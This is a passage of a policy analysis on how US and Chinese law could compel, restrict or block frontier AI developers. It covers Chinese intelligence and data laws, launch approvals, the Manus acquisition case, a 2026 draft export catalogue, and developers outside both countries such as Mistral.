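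Officials might also get around the bill. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but Commerce could keep using export letters by claiming different grounds, such as keeping a model from foreign military intelligence. The summary also describes no limits on informal requests. A developer would be in a better position to refuse one because it would know what officials had to prove, but only if a court stopped Commerce from using export letters this way.

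The bill's effect on state law has attracted more attention. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promotes it as a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules, and it would stop states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) opposed Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, as written, but thought a similar bill that overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers would be "an excellent first step".

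Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It comes closer to true licensing because it would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying an advanced system. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

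In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to take up their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced a similar appeal in the House the next day. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records only that the bill was introduced and referred to two committees on the same day. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

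## Chinese laws requiring companies to assist the state

Several Chinese laws require every company, in very general terms, to help the security services. Chinese officials therefore have less difficulty applying existing law to AI developers than American officials, who have had to argue that statutes about steel, phone calls or foreign saboteurs also cover these companies. Lawyers disagree about how far the Chinese duties go and whether a company could rely on their limits in practice.

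### Duties to supply data and technical help

The best known of these laws is the National Intelligence Law. Three articles matter most in the Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), which includes amendments from 2018:

- Article 7: every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and keep any secrets they learn about it.
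- Article 8: intelligence work must follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.
- Article 14: intelligence agencies working lawfully may ask organisations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation.

The agencies are the state security organs (chiefly the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service), police intelligence units and military intelligence. Under Article 16, their officers may question people and inspect or take relevant files without a judge's permission, provided they have approval and the right credentials.

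The National Security Law of 2015 (in English in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2015) is mostly a statement of principles. Article 77 requires citizens and organisations to report threats, supply evidence truthfully and support the security services, the police and the military.

The Counter-Espionage Law, which China's legislature revised in 2023, is more specific. Article 26 lets state security officers inspect and take documents and data, and Article 41 requires internet companies to support their investigations (English text in China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). The revision also widened the definition of espionage, which used to cover state secrets and intelligence. According to NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, the definition now extends to any documents or data related to national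 security interests.

The Cybersecurity Law requires "network operators", which include companies that provide services over a network, to give technical support to police and state security organs. The amended version, the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security organs demand data.

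| Law | Who must help | Who can ask | Stated limits | Penalty for refusing or obstructing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Arts 7, 14 and 28 | all organisations and citizens | state security, police and military intelligence | lawful work; "necessary" help | for obstruction, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution |
| National Security Law, Arts 13 and 77 | all organisations and citizens | state security, police and the military | "necessary" help | whatever other laws provide |
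| Counter-Espionage Law, Arts 26, 59 and 60 | people and organisations that hold relevant data | state security | approval from the head of a city-level or higher bureau; no more data than the task needs | Data Security Law fines; for wilful obstruction, up to 10 days' detention and 30,000 yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law | network operators | police and state security | protecting national security or investigating crime | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in the original 2016 text |
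| Data Security Law, Arts 35 and 48 | organisations and individuals | police and state security | the same two purposes; "strict" approval procedures | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |

Under the Data Security Law, a company that refuses the Chinese police can be fined only up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and its managers can be personally fined up to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is ten times higher, at 5 million yuan, for a company that gives data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without permission.

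### Mobilisation and requisition

The laws above mostly concern information and help. Taking a company's property requires other powers, and most of those depend on an emergency.

Under Article 17 of the National Intelligence Law, intelligence officers may requisition vehicles, communication tools, sites and buildings. They must return the property promptly, pay for its use and compensate the owner for any loss. The article doesn't mention software or data.

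The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes much further, but its requisition powers apply only after China's national legislature decides on mobilisation because of a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. If official stockpiles can't meet the need in time, governments at county level or above may requisition civilian facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. They may alter what they requisition for military use, and must pay compensation. If a company refuses or stalls, officials can force it to comply and fine it.

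The government can also mobilise people. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must perform defence service unless exempt, which includes supporting military operations. An engineer in China might therefore be unable to avoid an order during a mobilisation by resigning, whereas an American engineer could resign to avoid one under the Defense Production Act.

Officials could clearly requisition a data centre under this law. Model weights are a harder case, because the law's definition of what can be requisitioned seems to list only physical things. But this may not help a developer much, since officials who took over the servers would also have the files on them. This interpretation is based only on the law's text, because there is no public record of a national mobilisation under it.

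### The dispute over Article 7

Much of the argument about Chinese companies abroad has concerned one sentence of the National Intelligence Law. Soon after the law passed, Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) called its obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and argued that it moved Chinese security law from defence to offence. In 2018, Samantha Hoffman and Elsa Kania similarly argued in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* that citizens and companies have a duty to take part in intelligence work wherever they are, and that no law clearly defines that work.

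The US government adopted this broad reading when it stopped American phone companies from spending federal subsidies on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. The US telecoms regulator found no apparent limit in Article 7 on the type of help officials could demand (FCC, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, 2020). The law's drafting history gives this reading some support. A draft from May 2017 listed the kinds of body it covered, including companies and political parties, while the final version has only "organisations" (Carlsson, *Kinas underrättelselag*, 2025). Carlsson thinks the legislators wanted to leave nobody out.

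Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University, however, argued in an article that intelligence work under the National Intelligence Law must be defensive and that Article 7 doesn't authorize pre-emptive spying. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) treats his article as part of an official effort to defend the law abroad. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, made a more careful version of the argument in 2024. He doubted that anyone meant Article 7 to require active spying. He pointed out that the help must be "in accordance with law", which could include China's privacy law, and that the penalties apply to obstructing intelligence work, not to declining to take part.

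The phrase "in accordance with law" in Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law could mean that a company owes only the help that another provision specifically requires. It could also be a stock phrase that appears throughout Chinese legislation and may add little. The narrow reading fits Article 7 better, because Articles 14 and 16 would be largely redundant if Article 7 already required unlimited obedience. But Article 14 weakens the narrow reading, because it lets agencies request help and requires only that the help be necessary.

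The penalties are also less clear than Daum suggests. Hoffman and Kania quote 2017 rules under the Counter-Espionage Law that treated refusing to give legally required assistance as intentional obstruction. Those rules covered counter-espionage rather than intelligence work in general, but an agency could easily apply the same reasoning more broadly.

#### The Huawei opinions

According to the Financial Times, Huawei commissioned a 37-page legal opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and gave it to the American regulator. The opinion argued that Chinese law did not let officials order Huawei to plant backdoors in its equipment, and that Huawei's foreign subsidiaries were outside the intelligence law's territorial reach. Huawei then had the British firm Clifford Chance review the opinion.

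Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, rejected the opinion. According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, he objected that it assumed courts could hold the government to the text of the law. In a blog post reprinted in *Huawei* (2019), Clarke noted that another American scholar, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, had largely supported Huawei's position.

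The opinions deserve some suspicion. *Lawfare by proxy*, published by Sinopsis, a Czech project critical of Beijing, reports that one of Zhong Lun's authors was a Communist Party member who had received an official award for party membership, and that Clifford Chance expressly said its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. The American regulator's evidence has a similar weakness. As evidence of the law's broad scope, the regulator relied partly on Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), in which the Swedish law firm read an English translation literally and warned that it was not interpreting the law as part of China's legal system.

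Zhong Lun and Clarke were partly answering different questions. Huawei's expert conceded to the regulator that his legal view left out political realities, which were Clarke's main concern.

#### What evidence there is of use

There is very little public evidence that anyone has used Article 7 against a technology company. There is no known published Chinese case in which an agency cited it to make a company hand over foreigners' data, and Huawei says it has never been asked to do intelligence work. But under the law's secrecy rules, a request might leave no public trace, so the lack of known cases proves little about whether the article has been used.

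Chinese agencies obtained user data from companies well before the 2017 law. In 2004 the Beijing State Security Bureau asked Yahoo's Chinese operation for details of an email account belonging to the journalist Shi Tao. Yahoo supplied them, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for sending a government memo abroad. The case fits Carlsson's argument that the 2017 law confirmed an existing practice and made little practical difference to Chinese citizens.

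An agency that wants user data doesn't need Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, because the Data Security Law and the Counter-Espionage Law both impose specific duties to hand data over, with fines for noncompliance. The dispute over Article 7 matters more when an agency wants something that no other law mentions.

### Why refusing is hard whatever the statutes allow

#### Courts that can't easily stop an order

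Chinese law gives companies a few ways to object. A company can report an intelligence officer who exceeds his powers, and Article 27 of the National Intelligence Law forbids retaliation for doing so. A company fined under the Counter-Espionage Law can ask for an official review and then sue. Chinese businesses sometimes win ordinary lawsuits against officials.

Companies have limited ways to challenge government demands in court in security cases. The Counter-Espionage Law gives them a right to sue over penalties, coercive measures and licences, but doesn't clearly extend it to demands for data. The Supreme People's Court has also told judges not to hear administrative lawsuits over actions that the Criminal Procedure Law explicitly authorises police and state security organs to take. A developer might therefore have to refuse a demand and then challenge the resulting fine, while the agency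 looked for another way to get the data.

Judges are also not independent of the Party. The FCC quotes Zhou Qiang, then head of the Supreme People's Court, telling courts to resist the Western idea of "judicial independence". It adds that judges must support the Party's leadership and that the Party appoints, promotes and dismisses them. The FCC was building a case against Huawei, but this part of it is fairly secure because official Chinese doctrine openly rejects the separation of powers. No Chinese court is known to have blocked a state security organ's demand to a technology company.

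#### The Party and the state inside companies

China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Party activity, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work. Scholars disagree about how much these branches control. Hawes argues in *Huawei* that private companies have largely co-opted them for commercial purposes, and that the number of private companies with Party committees declined for a time. The American regulator cited complaints from Western companies that Party committees were guiding their Chinese affiliates.

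A company's Party committee that spends most of its time on training and staff events may still be a convenient channel when officials want something. ByteDance shows how a private company can respond to official pressure. After regulators shut down its popular joke app in April 2018, its founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized for straying from socialist values and promised to strengthen the company's Party work and hire thousands more content reviewers.

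The state also owns small stakes in some developers' businesses. In 2021 an investor backed by the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. That director can't outvote the other two but can see the subsidiary's plans and raise objections early. State-linked investors have also taken small stakes in Alibaba subsidiaries.

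Other developers have different ties to the state. In March 2025 Z.ai, then called Zhipu, raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled his company that year through a partnership that owned 99% of it. Shareholdings may not matter very much, since the statutes apply equally to DeepSeek.

#### Secrecy

Article 29 allows up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution, for leaking secrets about intelligence work. Carlsson notes that China has also begun to protect "work secrets", information that isn't a state secret but could cause harm if leaked.

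American companies face gag orders too, but some publish at least rough counts of the demands they receive. Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question* found that DeepSeek had provided no transparency about possible access by Chinese authorities. If the Ministry of State Security approached DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot on the same day, none could safely ask the others how they had responded.

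#### Companies that refused or bargained

Chinese companies have sometimes resisted officials, at least for a while. In 2019 Tencent and Alibaba's financial affiliate, now called Ant Group, reportedly refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Regulators stopped Ant's enormous share sale in November 2020, and in September 2021, about two years after the refusal, Ant's consumer credit service said it was sharing data with the central bank. The refusal may not be why regulators stopped the sale, since Ant had other disputes with them and its founder, Jack Ma, had just criticized them in public.

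Officials evidently don't have to rely on the penalties in the table above. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, although officials had reportedly urged it to wait. A few days later the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. In 2022 the regulator fined Didi 8 billion yuan for violating data laws, more than ten thousand times the fine for refusing to hand over data.

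Apple reported more success in refusing. Its general counsel told Congress in 2016 that Chinese authorities had asked for its source code within the previous two years and that it had declined. But Apple is an American company with a huge manufacturing business in China, so officials had reasons not to push it too far. Google moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010 rather than keep censoring results. The American regulator thought a company headquartered in China probably wouldn't have that option.

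None of these disputes is publicly known to have involved an order from an intelligence agency. They show that Chinese officials sometimes tolerate bargaining over commercial matters, but not that a company could refuse the Ministry of State Security.

### A request for a foreign user's conversations

Suppose Chinese state security officers want to read a German journalist's conversations with DeepSeek's hosted chatbot. According to Christakis, DeepSeek collects data directly from users around the world and stores it in China. The officers therefore don't need Chinese law to reach a server or subsidiary abroad, so the argument over Huawei's foreign subsidiaries doesn't apply. In 2019 a Chinese vice-minister said that Beijing asks its companies to obey local laws when they are abroad, but these records would be in China.

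If the journalist had asked about a missile factory, officers could probably open an investigation under the broad 2023 definition of espionage. The head of a city-level state security bureau would approve the demand, and DeepSeek would have to provide the records and technical help to find them. CNA, an American defence research organisation, says China's security laws could justify access to encryption keys as well as data. If DeepSeek refused, the officers could fine it and seek approval to inspect its equipment.

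DeepSeek could object that the officers had asked for more than the task required, but it could not take that objection to a judge before handing the data over, and it could not safely warn the journalist. European privacy law would still apply to DeepSeek, as Christakis explains, but European regulators have not persuaded it to store Europeans' data outside China. The Data Security Law would also forbid DeepSeek from giving the records to German police without Chinese approval.

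An American developer that received a Section 702 directive could at least challenge it before the FISA court. DeepSeek has no comparable court.

### A request to adapt a model

If the Ministry of State Security wanted Z.ai to retrain a model so that it sorted intercepted messages and stopped refusing certain requests, the disputed wording would matter, because none of the laws described here mentions retraining a model.

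The ministry would probably cite its power to ask for "necessary" assistance under Article 14, or the Cybersecurity Law's duty of technical support. Either would be enough if read broadly, but Z.ai could argue for a narrower reading, in which technical support means helping officials with an investigation on its existing systems, not building them a new product. The narrower reading seems to fit the Cybersecurity Law better, because that law limits the duty to protecting national security and investigating crime. But national security is such a broad purpose that a Chinese official could easily fit the project within it.

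The requisition powers would help the ministry less. Article 17 covers buildings and communication tools, not engineers' work, and the mobilisation law would require a national decision that is hard to imagine for one software project. In a war, though, the government could take the data centre and perhaps order the engineers to stay.

The ministry would more likely hire the company than order it to help. Article 12 lets intelligence agencies form cooperative relationships with organisations and commission work from them. A developer with government customers and state investors may take such a contract without an order. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025, alleging that it had helped modernize China's military, which the company denied.

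Published weights make the developer's consent even less important. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that banned military use, but a month later it released R1 under a standard open-source licence without that ban. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. A contractor could download the model and adapt it without asking the company, so these tenders don't show that DeepSeek agreed to anything or that anyone compelled it.

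## Chinese control over releases, sales and exports

China's rules on launching, selling and exporting AI are more specific than its laws on assisting the security services, which are vague and which officials rarely use in public. Ministries enforce the AI rules openly. In 2026 the government tightened its control over when AI companies and their technology can leave the country.

### Approval before a public launch

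In August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies brought in interim measures on generative AI. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that only does research, uses its model internally or serves only foreigners doesn't need approval under them.

The measures require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and ban incitement to subvert the state, pornography, discrimination and harmful false information. Services that can influence public opinion, which in practice includes nearly any public chatbot, must pass a security assessment and complete a filing before launch.

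The developer starts by testing its own model. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses anything political. The regulator's provincial office reviews the results and tests the model before sending the application to Beijing.

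More than 700 models had approval by the end of 2025, which suggests that approval is now fairly routine. The regulator names only the models that pass, so refusals rarely become public. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process took months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the first approvals came through.

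Apple's AI features for Chinese iPhones, which use Alibaba's Qwen model, took much longer. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the regulator was holding up approval because of trade tensions with Washington. If that was the reason, officials were using a rule about content as leverage in a trade dispute. Caixin (财新网, 2026), a Chinese business news site, reported in October 2026 that a test version was due at the end of that month.

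The regulator can also change what every developer offers in China. In April 2026 it issued rules on AI services that imitate human personality for lasting emotional contact, to take effect on 15 July. Rong (荣, 2026) writes in the magazine South Reviews, in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, that the rules bar under-18s from virtual romances and require services to remind adults every two hours that they aren't talking to a human.

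Tencent removed its customised agents in June, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance then announced that they would remove theirs from Qwen and Doubao by 15 July. ByteDance described its removal as a product adjustment, so the rules may not have required every removal. But a user who lost a companion on Doubao couldn't switch to the same feature on Qwen.

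### Manus and the attempt to leave

Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. Its Chinese founders developed it in China, and it attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025. That summer they moved the company's headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus and build the technology into products such as its own AI assistant. Rong puts the price at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

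Several Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the foreign investment review office of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that the deal was over and that it was independent again.

A company in Singapore and a buyer in California had obeyed an order from Beijing. Chinese commentators justified the order on the grounds that the technology came from China. Rong describes the Singapore company as a shell for selling Chinese technology to an American giant. Rong also cites a Fudan University institute that compared such moves to taking a bath, presumably to wash off a company's Chinese origins.

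The government also had more practical ways to get its order obeyed. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review. Meta doesn't run its social networks in China, but it earned about $18 billion from advertisers there in 2024, so it had a good reason not to fight the order. There is no public evidence that officials threatened this income.

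The Manus case is an imperfect guide to how China would treat a frontier developer, because Manus relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. But a frontier developer would probably find it harder to leave China, because it has many more researchers there and data centres it can't move, and officials would have more reason to want it to stay. The case also doesn't show what would happen to a company that Chinese founders had set up abroad from the start.

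In 2026, China also opened investigations into other AI start-ups that, like Manus, had moved abroad, to find out whether they had broken export control laws, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

### Limits on travel and overseas investment

The Exit and Entry Administration Law lets central government departments stop a citizen from leaving China if they think the departure could harm national security or interests. Officials have also used less formal methods to limit AI researchers' travel. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. The Straits Times has since reported that China expanded travel curbs to "top AI talent at private firms".

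These reports don't establish how many people the limits affect, but the limits matter because a developer can't easily move abroad if its best researchers have to stay behind.

The State Council, China's cabinet, also issued new rules on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Reuters described them as tightening control over overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. Rong explains that the rules govern what companies do with their people and shares, while the export catalogue defines which technologies the state wants to keep. Officials stopped the Manus sale only after Meta announced it. Under the new rules, they could probably have stepped in when the company first moved to Singapore.

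### Talks with the developers

In June and early July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce held meetings with leading technology companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Three people familiar with the meetings told Reuters that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. Officials from the state planning agency also attended.

Two of the sources said the limits under discussion could cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. One source said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two sources thought the limits might apply only to future models.

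Chinese officials apparently worried that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. They were also aware that the most advanced Chinese models could become dangerous in other people's hands. In May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Basic tools would need a simple filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models private or offer them only in China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the proposal, though publication doesn't make it government policy.

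The talks continued through the month. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a 21 July Financial Times report that the ministry was consulting AI and chip companies on how to tighten export controls.

Leaders of Chinese labs gave a different account at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, where they said the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Both accounts may be true, since officials can consult companies about a rule without yet telling them to change anything. The lab leaders also had an interest in reassuring foreign customers.

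### The draft export catalogue

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited and need a licence for those listed as restricted, according to an official briefing translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. They can export any other technology without a licence but must register the contract. A company that exports a listed technology without permission risks prosecution, or a fine of up to five times what it earned from the export.

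In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to make ByteDance sell TikTok, the ministries added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm that made TikTok valuable.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 more technologies. Announcement No. 48 of the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Of the 40, companies could not export 14 at all and would need a licence for 26, as a spokesperson for the ministry explained. (Those totals cover all three industries, so they don't show how many AI technologies China would ban.)

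The proposed AI bans are fairly narrow. They cover technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, models trained on China's "core data" (the most sensitive category in its data law), and high-performance agents designed mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

The licence requirement would reach much further. It would apply to the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, which Rong sets out:

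- training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights);
- its abilities rank in the top ten worldwide.

The first figure is the same as in the FRONTIER Act. A developer can work out the first two itself, but its rank depends on who does the ranking and what its competitors release next. An unchanged model could need a licence in October but not in December. A model trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence whatever its size.

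The draft would set separate thresholds for agents, including the ability to break a task into at least 20 steps with a stated accuracy and the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once. It would also restrict designs for many advanced chips and the technology for linking more than 10,000 of them in a cluster. Finished chips would stay outside the controls, because the catalogue covers the technology for making products, not the products themselves.

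#### What would need a licence

The ministry spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For a large model on the restricted list, the draft would work roughly as follows:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through an app, a website or a programming interface | no export licence |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | no export licence |
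| Has already published the weights | those weights are outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | automatic licence possible |
| Installs a closed model on a foreign customer's servers | ordinary licence |

The spokesperson said an automatic licence should let the company export as soon as it reports the transaction. The ministry would still learn about each new open release from these reports.

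Under the draft, a Chinese company could therefore sell foreigners access to its best model without asking the Ministry of Commerce, as long as the model stayed on the company's servers in China. By contrast, the US letter to Anthropic in June required a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5.

#### Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0

TMTPost's (钛媒体) *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* puts Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the threshold. Moonshot has already published the weights, so foreigners could go on downloading and using them. Moonshot would need an automatic licence to publish the weights of a successor of the same size. If it instead kept those weights private and let a German bank install a copy, it would need an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse.

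Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than two trillion parameters, but it is closed, so the exemption for published technology doesn't apply. Baidu could still sell access to the model over the internet, but would need an ordinary licence to install it in a foreign customer's data centre. If Baidu had trained ERNIE 5.0 on core data, it couldn't export the model's technology at all.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the limit, but Rong ranks it in the world's top ten. DeepSeek has published the full weights under a permissive licence, so the restriction has little effect on it. A closed model of the same size and quality would need a licence because of its ranking.

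#### How the companies influenced the draft

The draft is milder than some of the ideas officials discussed in the summer, since it does not restrict foreign access to hosted models and makes open releases easy. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gives one explanation. It reports that ministries began preparing the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said that the technical limits changed between versions and that the final text reflected many of the companies' concerns.

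The account is partly an effort to calm foreign worries about a Chinese "AI ban", so it may overstate how much officials listened. But it is consistent with the difference between the July reports and the October text. Chinese developers seem to have gained more by lobbying before the ministries wrote the rule than any could expect to gain by refusing to obey it.

### Registration while the draft is pending

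The ministries started collecting information before the list was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register on a government website before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and the requirement also covers exports that had already begun. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Each company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

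Under the ministry's announcement, a company must register in four situations:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner, or the person who actually controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
4. The ministry tells it to register for some other reason.

The rule on foreign ownership would cover a sale like the one Manus tried to make. Like the US Commerce Department's is-informed letters, the ministry's power to add other cases would let officials extend the duty to a particular company without rewriting the rule. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), warned that registration would also affect cross-border investments and corporate deals.

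On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing for overseas use. The report didn't name the models. It is the best evidence so far of how the system works in practice, and it suggests that registration takes days at most. But it comes from one state-affiliated outlet and covers only two companies, which officials had strong reason to treat well while foreign customers were watching.

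Registration isn't a licence, and the announcement gives no grounds for refusing it. However, the same article says the wider system will let regulators precisely identify and cut off technology transfers that could endanger national security, which they could hardly do without knowing who is exporting what.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final catalogue is known to have been published by early December 2026, so the 10²⁶ threshold and the licence requirements were probably still proposals. The duty to register, however, was already binding. The previous revision went from draft to final text between January and July 2025.

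### Why Beijing lets its developers publish and sell abroad

Open models help Chinese companies find customers. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, explains that developers hope to win market share by giving the weights away and then earn money from cloud and support services. By its count, four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese. Under a general ban on publishing weights, China would lose that lead, and foreign companies might return to American suppliers.

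There are diplomatic reasons too. In July President Xi Jinping used his speech at the Shanghai conference to reaffirm China's commitment to open-source AI, according to Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026). He also presented the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body with its headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. The draft catalogue promises its members easier access to Chinese technology. (Yuyuan Tantian criticises Washington for dividing countries into camps over AI exports, but this promise looks like a gentler version of the same thing.)

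These reasons could weaken if Chinese models became much better at hacking. Asia Society suggests that support for open weights may be less durable than Chinese labs believe. Trivium China reads Xi's speech as putting stability ahead of short-term gains. The draft already includes a ban on exporting technology for generating malicious code, and officials might decide that a general-purpose model that could do the same was too dangerous to publish.

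Acting on that decision wouldn't require a new law, because the Foreign Trade Law already lets the ministries revise the catalogue. The spokesperson said that they would keep adjusting it as technology developed. Once the catalogue is in force, the ministries could require ordinary licences for open releases instead of granting automatic ones, and the change would apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai at the same time.

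## Foreign developers, relocation and published weights

The American letter of June 2026 and the controls China proposed that October each depend on developers being in the country of the government that regulates them. A developer in a third country might be able to ignore both governments, and an American or Chinese developer might try to move abroad. Once a company has published a model's weights, copies may also exist in countries where neither government can give orders.

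### Developers in other countries

The strongest developer outside the United States and China is probably Mistral AI, which three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023. Artificial Analysis tested a preview of Mistral's trillion-parameter model, Large 4, in October 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it scored higher than any other model from outside the United States and China, but lower than open-weight models from the Chinese developers Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

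Mistral trained the model for three more weeks and then published the weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the final version scored 41%, about the same as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice president, told her that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity as well as coding. But in Mistral's own release, Large 4 scored 51% on a cybersecurity index, behind Xiaomi's model at 56% and DeepSeek's at 57%.

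Mistral has far less computing power than the American developers. It trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Stock put the training cluster's size at 10 megawatts. OpenAI was using about 190 times as much power at the end of 2025, although that figure includes the computers that serve its customers.

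Because Mistral owns its training cluster, the US government couldn't stop it from training by giving orders to Amazon or Microsoft. But Mistral depends on the United States for chips and some of its funding. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a €3 billion funding round led by Samsung. Nvidia, Salesforce's investment arm, funds managed by BlackRock and several American venture capital firms also took part. Minority investors can't make Mistral obey Washington, but the Commerce Department could require a licence for the next shipment of Nvidia chips to France. That would slow Mistral's next model without affecting Large 4.

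Mistral also has to obey French law. Since 2023, the French government has been able to requisition people, goods and services if there is a threat to activities essential to the life of the nation.

Other efforts are further from the frontier or build on another developer's model. Cohere, a Canadian developer whose investors include Nvidia, has merged with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and Singapore's national model both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba can't take back the weights both projects started from, but they depend on Alibaba or another developer to publish a better base model.

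### Google DeepMind and British law

Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google, which bought it in 2014, is American. If the Commerce Department sent Google a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, Google would need a licence to let DeepMind's British researchers use a model they had helped build.

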